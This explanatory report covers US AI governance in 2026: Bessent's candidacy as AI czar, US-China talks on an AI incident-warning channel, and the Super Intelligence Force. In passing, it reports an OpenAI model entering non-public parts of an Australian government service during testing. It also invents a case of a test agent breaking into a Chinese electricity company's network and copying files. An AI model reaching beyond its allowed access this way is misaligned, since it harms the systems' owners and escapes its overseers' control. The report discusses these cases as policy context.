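Bessent's plan for government shares in AI companies had much less to do with safety. OpenAI first suggested in 2025 that the industry might give the public a stake, and by June 2026 Trump was talking about AI companies "giving back something to the public". Bessent wanted to use any shares to seed Trump Accounts, the children's accounts that Congress created in 2025. The government puts in $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and children generally cannot withdraw it before they turn 18.

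Lutnick's sovereign wealth fund would instead be a pool of government-owned investments. Each secretary favoured something close to his own work. The Treasury is responsible for Trump Accounts, while Lutnick had negotiated government stakes in companies that supply critical minerals and had discussed a "national and economic security fund" for Japanese and South Korean investments. Another problem for his plan was that the administration had dropped the idea of a sovereign wealth fund the year before, partly because of worries about the national debt.

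Neither man had an answer to the more basic objections. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time, and asked what a public share would mean without them. The lack of dividends is less of a problem for Bessent's plan, because a child born in 2026 can wait until 2044 for the shares to rise in value. But the accounts can hold only broad index funds, so Congress would have to change the rules or the government would have to sell the shares and deposit the cash.

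The plan also fits Bessent's wider push that same month to put every American in the stock market, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Scott Bessent calls Mamdani ‘leader of the Democratic Party’*. That is a reasonable goal for a Treasury secretary, but it could be awkward for an AI czar. If millions of children held a stake in OpenAI, any official who wanted to restrict the company would have to explain why he was lowering the value of their savings.

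### How Bessent described his own role

On 23 June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and that he thought about AI every day. He said the administration was trying to "optimize a very difficult calculus" between innovation and safety so that the United States could keep its lead over China.

The prepared text of his speech, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, includes none of this and mentions AI only once, in a list of strategic industries, between semiconductors and quantum computing. He must have made the remarks about his role at another point in the evening, perhaps in answer to a question. They still describe his position fairly, and "one of" is accurate, since Axios had named four other people running AI policy days before.

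His other public statements are similar. In a television interview that spring, he said Americans should worry about AI-driven attacks on their bank accounts. Fox News quotes him describing "a step change in the power of one large language model" and predicting the same from other companies. But when the Treasury held a series of discussions on AI in finance, he stressed that the countries that "deploy this technology most effectively" would shape the next era of growth. He seems to think of safety mostly as something the country needs in order to adopt AI quickly and stay ahead of China. That would have made him easier for Trump to appoint than someone who wanted to slow the industry down.

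### Whether financial expertise is enough

Two anonymous sources praised Bessent as a "sober actor" whom business trusted and as more reasonable than Hegseth. These remarks are weak evidence by themselves. A source who wanted more influence for the Treasury would say the same thing, and Hegseth was in a feud, which made it easy to seem reasonable by comparison. The named officials who praised Bessent, Hassett and Mullin, were his colleagues. His actions are better evidence. He told the Senate that he was in contact with "all the large language model labs", and he had shown that he could convene bank executives at short notice.

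Some of what a financial official knows carries over to AI. People who worry about financial crises look for systems that everyone depends on and for failures that spread between institutions. They are used to acting before they have proof, because a bank run can't be prevented once it is obvious. They also have to get competing companies to share bad news in private. All of this is useful when a new model might help criminals attack payment systems, a danger Bessent was quick to see.

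But cyber risk is difficult to measure even in finance. Regulators make banks hold some capital against cyberattacks, and Bloomberg notes that banks have sometimes resented this, because such losses are harder to estimate than losses on loans or trades. Other dangers from AI are even harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of past losses from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Regulators can order a bank that is short of capital to raise more, but researchers do not yet know how to make an AI system reliably do what people want.

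Nearly all of Bessent's known work on AI safety before September concerned hacking. The researchers whose warnings preceded Trump's promise of a new czar were worried about AI that improves itself and that people can't control. Little in Bessent's record suggests what he thought about that.

This would matter less if a czar only had to coordinate. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and a czar can ask government scientists whether a jailbreak is serious. But the czar has to know which scientists to ask and when to believe them over a company or a cabinet colleague. Bessent had years of experience to guide him on threats to banks. On most other AI questions, he would have depended on the technical agencies, including the office of Cairncross, with whom he was already at odds.

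## Bessent's AI talks with China

Gold and Talcott's other reason for taking Bessent seriously was his talks with China. On Sunday, 20 September, two days before their article appeared, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. By the end of the week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for such warnings but not on how it would work.

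### Why the Treasury had the task

Bessent got the AI talks because he was already running the trade talks. *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, a White House fact sheet from May 2025, named him and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the administration's negotiators on trade with China, and He Lifeng as their counterpart. By September 2026 the two teams had reached their eighth round of talks.

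On 24 September, China's commerce ministry spokesman said that Bessent and He, as the leads for their respective sides, had held a first dialogue on AI within the economic and trade talks, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry: the two sides held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade mechanism"). The same round also covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade deal.

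"First" applies only to the trade talks. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the Biden administration sent a delegation led by the National Security Council and the State Department, so the subject did not require a Treasury secretary. The practical argument for using one was that Bessent and He had been negotiating for sixteen months, and He was senior enough to take a proposal to Xi. The drawback is that with tariffs and AI safety on the same agenda, either side could hold up a warning system to win concessions on farm goods or chips, although there is no sign that anyone did so in September.

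### The proposal of 20 September

Bessent and Greer spoke to reporters that evening in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared AI to other cross-border activity and said the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency". In the remarks the AP reported, he did not say how serious an incident would have to be to require a warning, which office would send it, or how soon.

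China gave much less detail about the talks. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Bessent and He had discussed issues "relating to AI" and gave no specifics. The commerce ministry's statement four days later did not mention a notification mechanism either. Chinese officials may have been leaving the announcement to Xi, or they may not have decided yet. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the AP that the mechanism was an "initial outcome" of the talks, but at that point it was only an American proposal.

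Trump could easily accept the proposed warning system because it did not require any company to slow down. He had been resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi was in Washington from Wednesday to Friday that week and held his main talks with Trump on Thursday, 24 September. On Friday, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders had finished without an AI agreement. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet with two results: a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Trump also ruled Bessent out as czar that day.

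*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly identical wording from the American and Chinese governments. Both said that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both counted the New York meeting as the first.

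The two governments differed openly about what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's own announcement used "AI" throughout. The choice of term hardly matters in itself, but the discrepancy is a reason to check later American accounts against Chinese ones.

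Berkowitz also says that Bessent focused on the channel during the weekend talks, so Bessent can fairly claim some credit for the result, though its value is less certain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

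### A hypothetical incident

In this invented case, an American company is testing an AI agent with internet access. The agent is supposed to look for flaws in a copy of some industrial software, but it gets into the real network of an electricity company in southern China and copies some files. Nothing breaks. Two days later, the American engineers work out what happened.

A somewhat similar incident has happened outside China. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

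In the invented case, the company would first have to report the break-in, because the agreement is between two governments and Washington can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. An official would then have to judge whether the break-in was serious enough to tell Beijing. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The fact sheet mentioned only "SI incidents", and by November he was speaking of serious ones. A break-in at an electricity company is plainly an "SI incident". Whether it is also serious or could affect national security depends on how much weight officials give to the agent having done no damage.

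The administration would also have to settle who decides. Bessent proposed the channel, but Cairncross, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies could all claim a role in the decision. An intelligence official might object that explaining how the agent got in would reveal a flaw that American spies were using. Another official might want to wait until engineers knew which files the agent had copied.

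Waiting is also dangerous, because the electricity company might discover the intrusion first and see only an American system inside its network. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack, since the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

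A quick warning would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had planned the intrusion would also have reason to call it an accident, so American officials might need to name the model or hand over records of what it did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information. That may be too little to persuade a suspicious government. Even if China accepted the explanation, it is unclear whether it could ask for anything more, such as proof that the company had deleted the files.

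Open models, which anyone can download and run, raise a separate problem. If criminals in a third country modified a Chinese open model and used it against an American hospital, the developer might never find out, because the model would be running on someone else's computers. According to EconoTimes, Bessent's plan would have each government report serious incidents involving "its" models, but it is not obvious that the modified model would still be China's.

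Chinese commentators had noticed most of these gaps. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks to answer: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue") reprints the post. It adds that, according to someone involved on the Chinese side, the two countries had very little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. That would explain why the announcement was so vague. It also means Bessent's proposal reached the leaders before anyone had worked out the details.

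### What happened in November

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning gave no details and told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue take place?").

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes noted a week later that China's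 public summary of the agenda did not include these subjects, and the governments still had not announced a separate date for the talks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, back from China, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person's involvement. The first description would apply to a single drone choosing a target, while the second might be satisfied if a general approved an operation and left the rest to machines.

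Xinhua's account was again more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Bessent may well have been describing a real exchange between Xi and Trump. Xi had accepted a narrower version of the principle in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But without a Chinese statement or a text to compare, it is hard to know what Xi accepted this time.

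It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor the CNBC remarks that Reuters reported mention a session. Five days after the summit, the photo caption on a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), or "What should the US and China discuss next on AI?"). Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If there was a separate session, it is not known who led it or whether it settled anything about the incident channel.

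### Whether Bessent needed the title

Bessent kept working on AI with China after Trump ruled him out as czar. Clayton had held the post for five weeks when Bessent gave his New York speech, but Bessent was still explaining American policy on the dialogue. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury secretary: US and China start new round of AI dialogue") quotes him as saying that the administration had begun the dialogue on Trump's instructions. After Shenzhen, he was again the official describing the results on television. The Reuters story about that interview mentions Lutnick but not Clayton.

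It is unclear whether Bessent formally led the dialogue in November, because the September announcement of it did not name a leader. But China's commerce ministry had said that the country would pursue the follow-up work within the trade talks, where Bessent was He Lifeng's counterpart. As long as that arrangement continued, he had a place in the AI discussions, whoever was czar.

His success with China was therefore stronger evidence of his ability than of a need to give him the job. Bessent had brought the proposal to He without the title, and he kept most of this work when someone else got it. Any difference the title made would probably have been in Washington. Bessent could offer to compare testing methods with China, but Lutnick's Commerce Department did much of the government's testing and controlled chip exports. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the department tightened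 China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he played them down on CNBC and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

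## The case for leaving Bessent at Treasury

Even someone who thought Bessent had done well on AI could oppose making him czar. He already had a lot to do, and he was in a dispute with the official Congress had put in charge of coordinating cyber policy. A Treasury secretary might also be too worried about markets to restrict an industry that investors were counting on.

### Bessent's other duties

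NOTUS's *Nearly Half of Trump’s Treasury Appointees Have Left*, from August 2026, says that Bessent had "an enormous number of responsibilities". By September they included:

- managing the government's borrowing while bond prices were falling
- the trade talks with China, as well as the AI talks
- economic sanctions on Iran, which were part of the American war effort
- the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and the Treasury's share of the AI review process
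- the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had no confirmed commissioner.

Bessent was no longer formally the acting head of the IRS by then. His acting title, which he took in August 2025, expired on 6 March 2026 because federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days. But he kept most of the responsibility. The IRS (2026) said that he could still perform the duties of the vacant office, and that its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, ran the agency day to day and reported to him.

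Bessent also had fewer senior people to help him than most Treasury secretaries. NOTUS, citing the Partnership for Public Service, reported that seven of the 16 Treasury appointees confirmed by the Senate since January 2025 had left. The Obama and Biden administrations had lost none by the same point. The Treasury Department announced that Francis Brooke, who already had two other roles there, would take on the deputy secretary's duties. Mark Everson, who ran the IRS under George W. Bush, told NOTUS that he admired Bessent but that leaders who are "stretched too thin" can struggle to respond to a crisis.

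The bond market was the most likely source of one. The government borrows by selling bonds, and a bond's yield is roughly the interest rate investors demand for holding it. *Scott Bessent dared the $32 trillion bond market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that yields were rising towards 5% in early September. If the government refinanced all $32 trillion of its bonds at rates one percentage point higher, it would eventually pay about $320 billion more in interest each year.

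Bessent tried to push yields down by having the Treasury buy back some of its own long-term bonds. He expanded the programme on 19 August, and on 9 September the Treasury announced a further $6 billion purchase (Yardeni, 2026, *Bessent Tells Bond Vigilantes*). He also told investors "I am the house now", comparing himself to a casino that they would be foolish to bet against. Investors bet against him anyway, and by 2 October yields were at their highest since 2002 (Hanke and Walker, 2026, *Bessent said 'I am the house.' The bond market disagreed*). Two days later Bessent admitted, "I can't control the bond market" (quoted in MarketWatch, 2026, *What Bessent is now saying after bond yields didn't stop rising*).

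This is a limited argument for keeping Bessent at the Treasury. The $6 billion purchase was about 0.02% of the market, and Hanke and Walker thought the remedy was for Congress to create a fiscal commission with real authority. Bessent could not have fixed the deficit by spending more time on Treasury work. A stronger argument is that a bond crisis and an AI emergency might come in the same week and both require his personal attention.

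### How other officials managed two posts

Trump often gives officials a second job, so he was unlikely to rule Bessent out just for being busy. Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser in May 2025 while remaining secretary of state. Bisignano was already Social Security commissioner when he became chief executive of the IRS that October. Trump would soon do something similar with Clayton.

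Rubio's second job, as national security adviser, is the closest comparison because it involves coordinating departments from the White House, as an AI czar is supposed to do. Trump cut the National Security Council's staff heavily in 2025. By May 2026, only a handful of the remaining staff worked on cyber policy, and they did not seem to have been active in drafting the AI order, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026). A full-time adviser with so few people might have done no better, but the example suggests that giving a senior official a coordinating job achieves little without enough staff to do the work.

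Bisignano's case is better documented. Three Democratic senators warned in 2025 that his "split role" would worsen customer service at Social Security and that the IRS needed a full-time commissioner before the tax season (TaxProf Blog (2025)). The legal problems were easier to see than the problems the senators predicted. A March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) included a question about which of the commissioner's powers Bisignano was using and which Bessent was using. In August, the Treasury employees' union argued in a lawsuit that Bisignano could not constitutionally run the IRS without Senate confirmation (Heckman (2026), *IRS CEO’s call to end advanced leave should be ‘null and void’*).

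The IRS was also short-staffed. It lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) found that its headcount had barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 new hires. Warren and other senators opened an inquiry into whether Bisignano had misled Congress about staffing, according to *Warren, Dems investigate whether IRS CEO misled Congress* (Atkinson, 2026). But the cuts would also have been a problem for a commissioner with only one job.

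Bessent's time as acting commissioner is weak evidence that he could handle two demanding posts, because Bisignano ran the agency for most of it. A deputy could have done the same for him as AI czar, but would have had to ask cabinet secretaries for concessions without Bessent's rank or access to Trump.

### The dispute with Sean Cairncross

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 so that one person in the White House would coordinate cyber policy. When Mythos appeared in April 2026, that person was Sean Cairncross, a former chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee. He took charge of the response, organising meetings with companies and leading the drafting of an executive order.

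Politico reported in May that Bessent had been unhappy with Cairncross's pace since the early stages and that the two men disagreed over their "respective lanes". Bessent was worried about critical infrastructure and the financial system, and he was hearing the same from banks. Four of Politico's sources said Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan had told Bessent of his own concerns about the speed of the government's response.

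Politico's article contains the most detailed evidence against Cairncross. Four current officials and five industry representatives doubted that he had the urgency or the expertise for the task. His office had sent some companies a list of questions before meetings, including "What is the most effective role for the government?" He sometimes gave a short introduction, then left his chief of staff, who also had no background in technology or cyber policy, to run the meeting. His office had about three dozen people, compared with nearly 100 under Biden.

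All nine critics were anonymous, and some may have wanted Cairncross's job to go to someone else. Their complaint that he moved too slowly also sits awkwardly with three officials' claim that his office tried to rush the order through before other agencies were comfortable with its wording. The rush may have caused delays, since the first draft met so much resistance that officials more or less started again. Even so, the White House had an order ready for signing on 21 May, about six weeks after Bessent first summoned the banks. That is fast for a policy involving so many agencies, though it looks slower given the warning, which Politico also reported, that similar technology could be widely available in six to 18 months.

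Axios reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. His office did not respond to a request for comment, so there is no public account of what he thought Bessent had done wrong. The best evidence for Cairncross's view is the law that created his office. Bessent's work had also spread well beyond payment systems.

Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, supported the legal half of this argument but did not endorse Cairncross's performance. Frazier thought Congress was right to want a single coordinator and should give Cairncross's office "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy. He thought it was unclear whether the office was driving the response to Mythos, and noted that Cairncross had told senators he lacked a technical background in cyber. Bessent also lacked one. Frazier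 wanted to give the existing office more authority and more experts, but appointing the Treasury secretary as czar would have moved authority away from it.

The delay to the executive order did not show whether Bessent or Cairncross was right. Trump pulled it after Sacks objected, and neither man had any warning, according to Frazier. *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* describes how both then joined a group under Susie Wiles that wanted to revive it. They also favored similar approaches. In August, Cairncross told a security conference that strict rules could be obsolete within 48 hours and called for a flexible structure for sharing information between government and industry (CIO Dive (2026)). Bessent had set up roughly such a structure, Gold Eagle, the month before.

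There is some truth in the White House's statement that Bessent and Cairncross were "working closely together", but the spokesperson, Liz Huston, gave no examples, and she had defended Cairncross in similar terms in May. Her statement does not contradict the reports of a dispute, since two officials can attend the same meetings, support the same order and still resent each other. Axios's sources said the dispute had worsened after the export controls on Anthropic in June.

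Making Bessent czar would have given him a stronger claim to lead, but it would have put one party to the dispute in charge of settling it. He would have had the same problem with Lutnick. A czar from outside the departments would have been a more neutral judge. But without a czar, responsibility was divided. On 14 May, *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026) congratulated five officials on their handling of the threat from advanced AI: Bessent, Cairncross, Kratsios, Lutnick and Rubio. Any of them would probably have preferred to know who was in charge, even if it was someone else.

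### Whether a finance minister would put markets first

A Treasury secretary has to sell the government's debt and answer for the economy, which could make him reluctant to restrict AI companies when doing so might hurt share prices. If government testers found a dangerous ability in a new model a few days before a large bond auction, a czar with no other job could ask the company to withdraw the model, but Bessent would also have to consider a fall in the stock market and how it might affect the auction.

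The Treasury's own analysts gave some reason to take this seriously. In a leaked internal analysis obtained by NOTUS, they called AI companies a "significant risk" to the economic system, according to Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026). By September, White House officials were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy, according to a New York Times report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026). This evidence could support either side, because an official who knows that the economy depends on AI companies may want to supervise them more closely or may be afraid to intervene.

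Bessent's public remarks on AI that autumn were mostly reassuring. On 3 October, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he had criticised AI "alarmism", though he accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. In November, he blamed the public backlash against AI on how technology companies talked about it, according to WORLD's *Bessent blames tech company messaging for AI backlash* (2026). A researcher worried about losing control of AI would probably not have found either remark encouraging.

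But TechCentral.ie places Bessent and Wiles in a middle camp, between Hegseth, who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, and Sacks, who opposed even the voluntary review that Bessent and Wiles supported. Bessent had also called in the banks over Mythos when he could have kept quiet to avoid alarming investors. His concern for the financial system made him more cautious about AI in that case, but it might not when the danger is to something else.

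### Who spoke publicly about the idea

Very few people commented publicly on Bessent as a possible czar. Bolt called him a "MAGA favorite" in a headline, which suggests that some of Trump's supporters would have been pleased. Davis (2026), in a short Substack post titled *Scott Bessent Emerges as Trump’s Possible AI Czar*, described his portfolio as "already crowded". No named member of Congress, AI company or AI safety group seems to have publicly supported or opposed him, though they had only three days to do so before Trump ruled him out.

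The named people who praised Bessent were talking about his work in general. Nick Solheim of American Moment, a group that recruits staff for the pro-Trump movement, told NOTUS that he was doing "a fantastic job". Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told Semafor for an article about Iran that he was "very good at what he does". Criticism from Congress wasn't about the AI post either, though one letter raised a related subject. On 3 June, a letter to Bessent on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked what the Treasury was doing to protect the financial sector from AI-enabled attacks. A senator who doubted that Bessent had the banks' defences in order would have had an obvious reason not to give him the rest of AI policy, but the letter came more than three months before his name was linked to the post.

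### What Trump's reasons support

Trump's second reason, that Bessent was doing "such a great job at Treasury", is closest to the workload argument, though Trump said only that Bessent was valuable there, not that he was too busy. Bessent said in September that he and Trump had often discussed how the bond market had "taken out more governments than howitzers", according to Pringle (2026), in *'The bond market has taken down more governments than howitzers'*. With yields rising, a president might reasonably not want investors to think his Treasury secretary was distracted.

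Neither of Trump's reasons concerned the dispute with Cairncross or a finance minister's priorities. Those priorities would probably have worried Trump least, since he had just promised not to hinder the industry's growth. He may have had the dispute in mind, but a president would hardly mention it in a post praising Bessent.

Trump's first reason, that Bessent "doesn't want to" be czar, fits all three arguments. Bessent might have felt that he had enough to do, wanted to avoid more fights with colleagues, or seen that he could keep the China talks and Gold Eagle without the title. But he does not appear to have confirmed publicly that he didn't want the post, though he spoke to the press about AI and the bond market within days. Trump's word is the only direct evidence of what Bessent wanted in September 2026.

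## The choice of Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Two days after Gold reported that plans for a new czar were languishing, Trump told Axios he would name one within three or four days. He did so on Sunday, 4 October, in a Truth Social post that put Jay Clayton in charge of a group called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists its leaders:

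- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management and had been one of the names in circulation for czar in September.
- Emil Michael is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

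Ferguson, Kupor and Michael are vice chairs. The group reports to Trump and Susie Wiles. Wiles had worked on AI informally since the spring and now formally ranked above the officials who disagreed about AI.

In September Trump said the force would be "looking for BAD". He described a milder job in October, saying, according to Duster, that the force would "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement" with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Press accounts of the post include no reason for choosing Clayton.

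### The charter and its deadline

*Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes the Force's charter, which requires it to plan for "SI-enabled threats" to society without regulating so heavily that it holds back innovation and competition, and without allowing regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. In debates about AI, people often use the term for the fear that the biggest companies will ask for rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

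Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that a report on the technology's risks and opportunities was due within 120 days. It will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations will follow on how agencies could respond better with the powers they already have. The limit to existing powers is significant. If the Force concluded that companies should have to report every escape from a test environment, and no agency could require it, the obvious remedy would be a new law, which is outside what Clayton described.

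The 120 days started on Thursday, 15 October, rather than 4 October, because the Force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting that day, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

Kupor defended the light approach in an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He thought the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it, with unintended consequences. He said several federal agencies might each regulate part of AI, although it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

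Kupor's argument is good against rules that name particular techniques or limit computing power, because these can become obsolete in months. It is weaker against a rule requiring a company to tell the government within two days if its model breaks into someone else's network. Such a rule would make as much sense for a model released in 2028 as for one released in 2026.

### Whether the Treasury has a place

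The Treasury has a seat on the task force, but not a leading one. Riley relays a Journal report that Bessent would serve alongside Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks would advise from outside the government. The hierarchy is odd because Michael, who works for Hegseth at the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the group, while Hegseth is an ordinary member.

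Curi says Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, shared Sacks's wariness of new regulation, while Bessent and Wiles, the chief of staff to whom the Force reports, favoured some oversight. Kupor told Curi that "people have different views" but that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win.

Duster reports that Sacks had backed the idea of a slowdown, and quotes him advising AI executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is hard to reconcile with Curi's account. The remark reads more like a challenge to the companies to slow down on their own if they meant it, which would fit Sacks's opposition to government rules.

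Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is on neither list of members, although his department manages the voluntary reviews and by October had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bessent thus kept a formal say over AI policy that Lutnick, his rival in several disputes, does not appear to have received. It is unclear how much Bessent used it, and the published accounts of the Force's meetings do not mention him.

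### The order to say "super intelligence"

The Force got its name from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. According to Stan, the order also barred them from acknowledging the older term.

The order changes the government's vocabulary, but Trump can't use it to rewrite the many statutes in which Congress wrote "artificial intelligence". It could still cause confusion, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. An official who wants to warn colleagues about such AI now has to use the same word the government uses for a chatbot that drafts letters. In the charter, "SI-enabled threats" could mean anything from a convincing scam email to a system its developers can no longer control.

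It also means American officials use a different term from other governments. China kept "AI" in its own version of the September agreement, and Stan notes that in May the European Union ratified a Council of Europe treaty with "artificial intelligence" in its title.

### The case for an intelligence chief

Clayton made the main argument for his appointment in a CNBC interview at the end of September, a few days before he got the job. He called super intelligence a "national security issue" and argued against a pause because other countries would continue to develop the technology. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy", he said. He later told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

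If Clayton is right about the race, an intelligence chief has an advantage. The case for going faster depends on how close China is, what its laboratories can do and whether it would honour an agreement to slow down, and intelligence agencies exist partly to answer such questions. Bessent could learn a good deal from negotiating with He Lifeng, but he would have had to ask Clayton's agencies whether He Lifeng was telling the truth.

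The two jobs are also similar in form. The director of national intelligence oversees agencies that mostly belong to other departments, such as the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. He has to get them to share information and work towards common goals, much as a czar must with the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Curi reports that Clayton is expected to bring the same cohesion to the Force. This is a reasonable hope, but he had less than three months' practice, since the Senate confirmed him only in July.

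Clayton's argument against a pause does not fully address Amodei's proposal for more time between major advances. Riley treats Clayton's remark as a rejection of that proposal, while Duster presents it as a rejection of a "pause", which would be more drastic. Someone could think it foolish to stop while China continues and still want an extra month of testing before each release.

The race argument also works best for dangers that come from an enemy. Having better AI than China would help if China tried to use AI to break into American power stations. But the researchers whose warnings led to the new post were worried about systems that their own developers could not control, and such a system would be dangerous whichever country built it first. Clayton says little about that danger in his published remarks.

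### How Clayton compares with Bessent

Bessent made his career trading in financial markets, which Clayton regulated as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. Clayton then served as US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, before he became intelligence director.

Clayton's time at the SEC may be more useful for this job than his time in intelligence. American securities law relies heavily on companies to tell investors the truth, outside auditors to check what they say, and boards to answer for it. The administration has chosen a similar approach to AI safety. On the day he signed the terminology order, Trump signed a one-page voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. It commits each company to have an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical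 controls and a board committee that reviews compliance. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join.

According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight. If an auditor tells a listed company's board that its new model can bypass its safeguards, and the company then assures investors that the model is safe, the investors could sue and the SEC could investigate. Clayton understands this system better than Bessent does, and probably better than anyone else in the administration.

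This protection is limited, though. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed standards developed over decades, but no comparable standards exist for deciding whether an AI model is safe. And because securities law is meant to protect investors, it would give a developer less reason to worry about a model that did serious harm to outsiders but had little effect on the company's share price.

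Bessent's advantage was his experience with AI. He had been working on it since the spring, before Clayton took his intelligence post, and Axios did not include Clayton among the five people running AI policy in June.

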